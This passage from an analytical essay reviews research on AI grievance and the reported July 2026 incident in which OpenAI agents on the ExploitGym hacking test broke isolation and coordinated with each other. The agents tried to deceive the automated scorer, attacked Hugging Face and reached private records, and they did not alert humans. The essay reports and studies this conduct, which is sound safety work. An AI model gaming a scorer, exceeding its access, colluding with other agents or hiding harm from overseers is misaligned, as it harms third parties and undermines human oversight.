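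The shifts were only about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points. Imas and colleagues also report the largest shift, Sonnet's, as 0.6 standard deviations. If that shift was 0.3 points, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, which means Sonnet's answers normally varied so little that a small shift looks large when measured in standard deviations.

Neither pay nor rudeness made a big difference. Telling the models that a human-operated system had received more also had no large effect, even though this was the experiment's most obvious reason for AIs to resent humans. This is evidence against the idea that models respond to unfairness as such.

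The rejections resemble treatment that ignores conduct, because good work did not prevent them. Pay by coin flip also ignored conduct, but it had little effect. The repetitive work and the unexplained rejections always came together, so we can't tell which changed the answers.

In a smaller follow-up, Imas and colleagues asked models to write a note for a future instance of themselves. New instances that read notes from the repetitive condition gave more critical answers on average, even though their own work was easy. The notes were rarely political. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice", but also advised it to do the task as given if it found no way to object.

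Critics object that the models are role-playing. The models' training data is full of frustrated workers with bad managers, so a model in that situation produces what such a worker would probably write. Imas and colleagues largely accept this, but say a role can still affect decisions when an agent shortlists job applicants or judges an insurance claim. They also accept that some models showed signs of knowing they were in a study.

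Their reply is convincing about the practical risk, but the experiment measured only what models wrote. It did not test whether they worked less carefully or sabotaged anything, which the researchers plan to study next. The models also had no opportunity to give something up for another AI, so the results concern complaints and don't show whether models would act in solidarity.

### The attack on Hugging Face

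The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved actions with real consequences. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which means OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

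*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report.

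OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private records.

The attack grew out of a mistake. The agents had found a way to work out their flags without exploiting the flaw, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method and fail them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, but the agents looked for ways to deceive it and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

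### What the agents wanted

The investigators used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
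| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in their task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The main reason was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents, and to find solutions or other records for roughly 30 percent. Most joined mainly to pass the test, though about a fifth also joined to help others.

Some agents went further and risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had little time left or thought the scorer would fail them anyway. One that still had a large budget agreed after others pressed it to, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

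Another agent backed out of an experiment it had proposed. It put the chance that the experiment would be useful below 5 percent and the risk to its own task above 10 percent. These agents were willing to give up something for each other, but they often calculated how much first.

Wijk and colleagues also did not notice the usual collective action problem, in which agents would leave the shared work to others, as the households in the village tax example would. Agents freely posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending.

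There is no clear sign of grievance. The agents' quoted reasoning shows excitement and some frustration with other agents, but no complaint about how humans had treated them. This is weak evidence, because the investigators ran twelve searches of the full set of records and never looked for grievance. They did search for deception aimed at humans and found only a few cases, while attempts to deceive the automated scorer were common.

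Impossible tasks could still have influenced the agents through incentives. An agent that can't pass by following the rules gains nothing from following them, whether or not it resents the people who set the task. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Comparing how often agents with possible tasks and agents with impossible ones joined the attack would help show how much the impossible tasks mattered.

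### Refusals and quarrels

A few agents held back. One concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to stay out. Another kept using its illegitimate access to Hugging Face but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked accepted the veto.

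These were exceptions. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. Only three to six agents considered alerting humans, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Agents sometimes reported problems to the message board instead, as if the board were in charge.

The records may also understate how often agents refused, because OpenAI chose which transcripts to share by searching for agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were no more than 6 percent of them. Some of the others may have noticed the board and ignored it, but most probably never found it, so we can't count them as refusals.

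The agents that did join quarrelled with one another. One had asked others to leave its work alone, found that somebody had changed it anyway, and suspected recklessness or malice. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name, which set off an unwanted response. Agents then began signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking.

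The investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents worked together.

### Why they helped each other

Some agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay written before the METR investigation appeared, emphasises this identity and suggests that it could have spread through the messages and led agents to defer to the group. The essay proposes checking whether agents that used such language also did more for the others. Even if they did, that would not show whether the language caused the cooperation or only described it.

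A commenter on the essay preferred the simpler explanation that agents helped others because they expected help in return. One agent did reason that the collective might find a generally useful method if it freed up somebody's time. But Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades, and an agent whose run is about to end can't be repaid. The author replied that both explanations could be true.

Training may also explain the cooperation. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have taken requests on the message board for legitimate instructions. A quarter of the agents in the table had an assignment from another agent. The investigation did not cover whether training caused the cooperation.

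An AI-assisted essay in the newsletter Contraptions says that agents may also have been imitating roles or applying a general habit of being helpful. It argues that talk of helping "peers" can spread useful information without anything like human solidarity. This caution is reasonable, but if the habit leads agents to take risks for each other, people will face much the same danger.

General helpfulness doesn't easily explain why the agents did so little for humans. They harmed Hugging Face and warned nobody, which might suggest that they favoured their own kind. But they may have helped other agents because those agents were on the board asking for help, unlike the people at Hugging Face.

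About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Since both are OpenAI models, loyalty to copies, to OpenAI's agents or to AI in general would have looked the same. A safely isolated experiment could help distinguish these motives by putting agents from rival companies and human users on the same message board. Agents loyal to AI as a class would help a rival's agent before a human. Agents exchanging favours would help whoever could return them, and agents trained for teamwork might help anyone whose request looked like an assignment.
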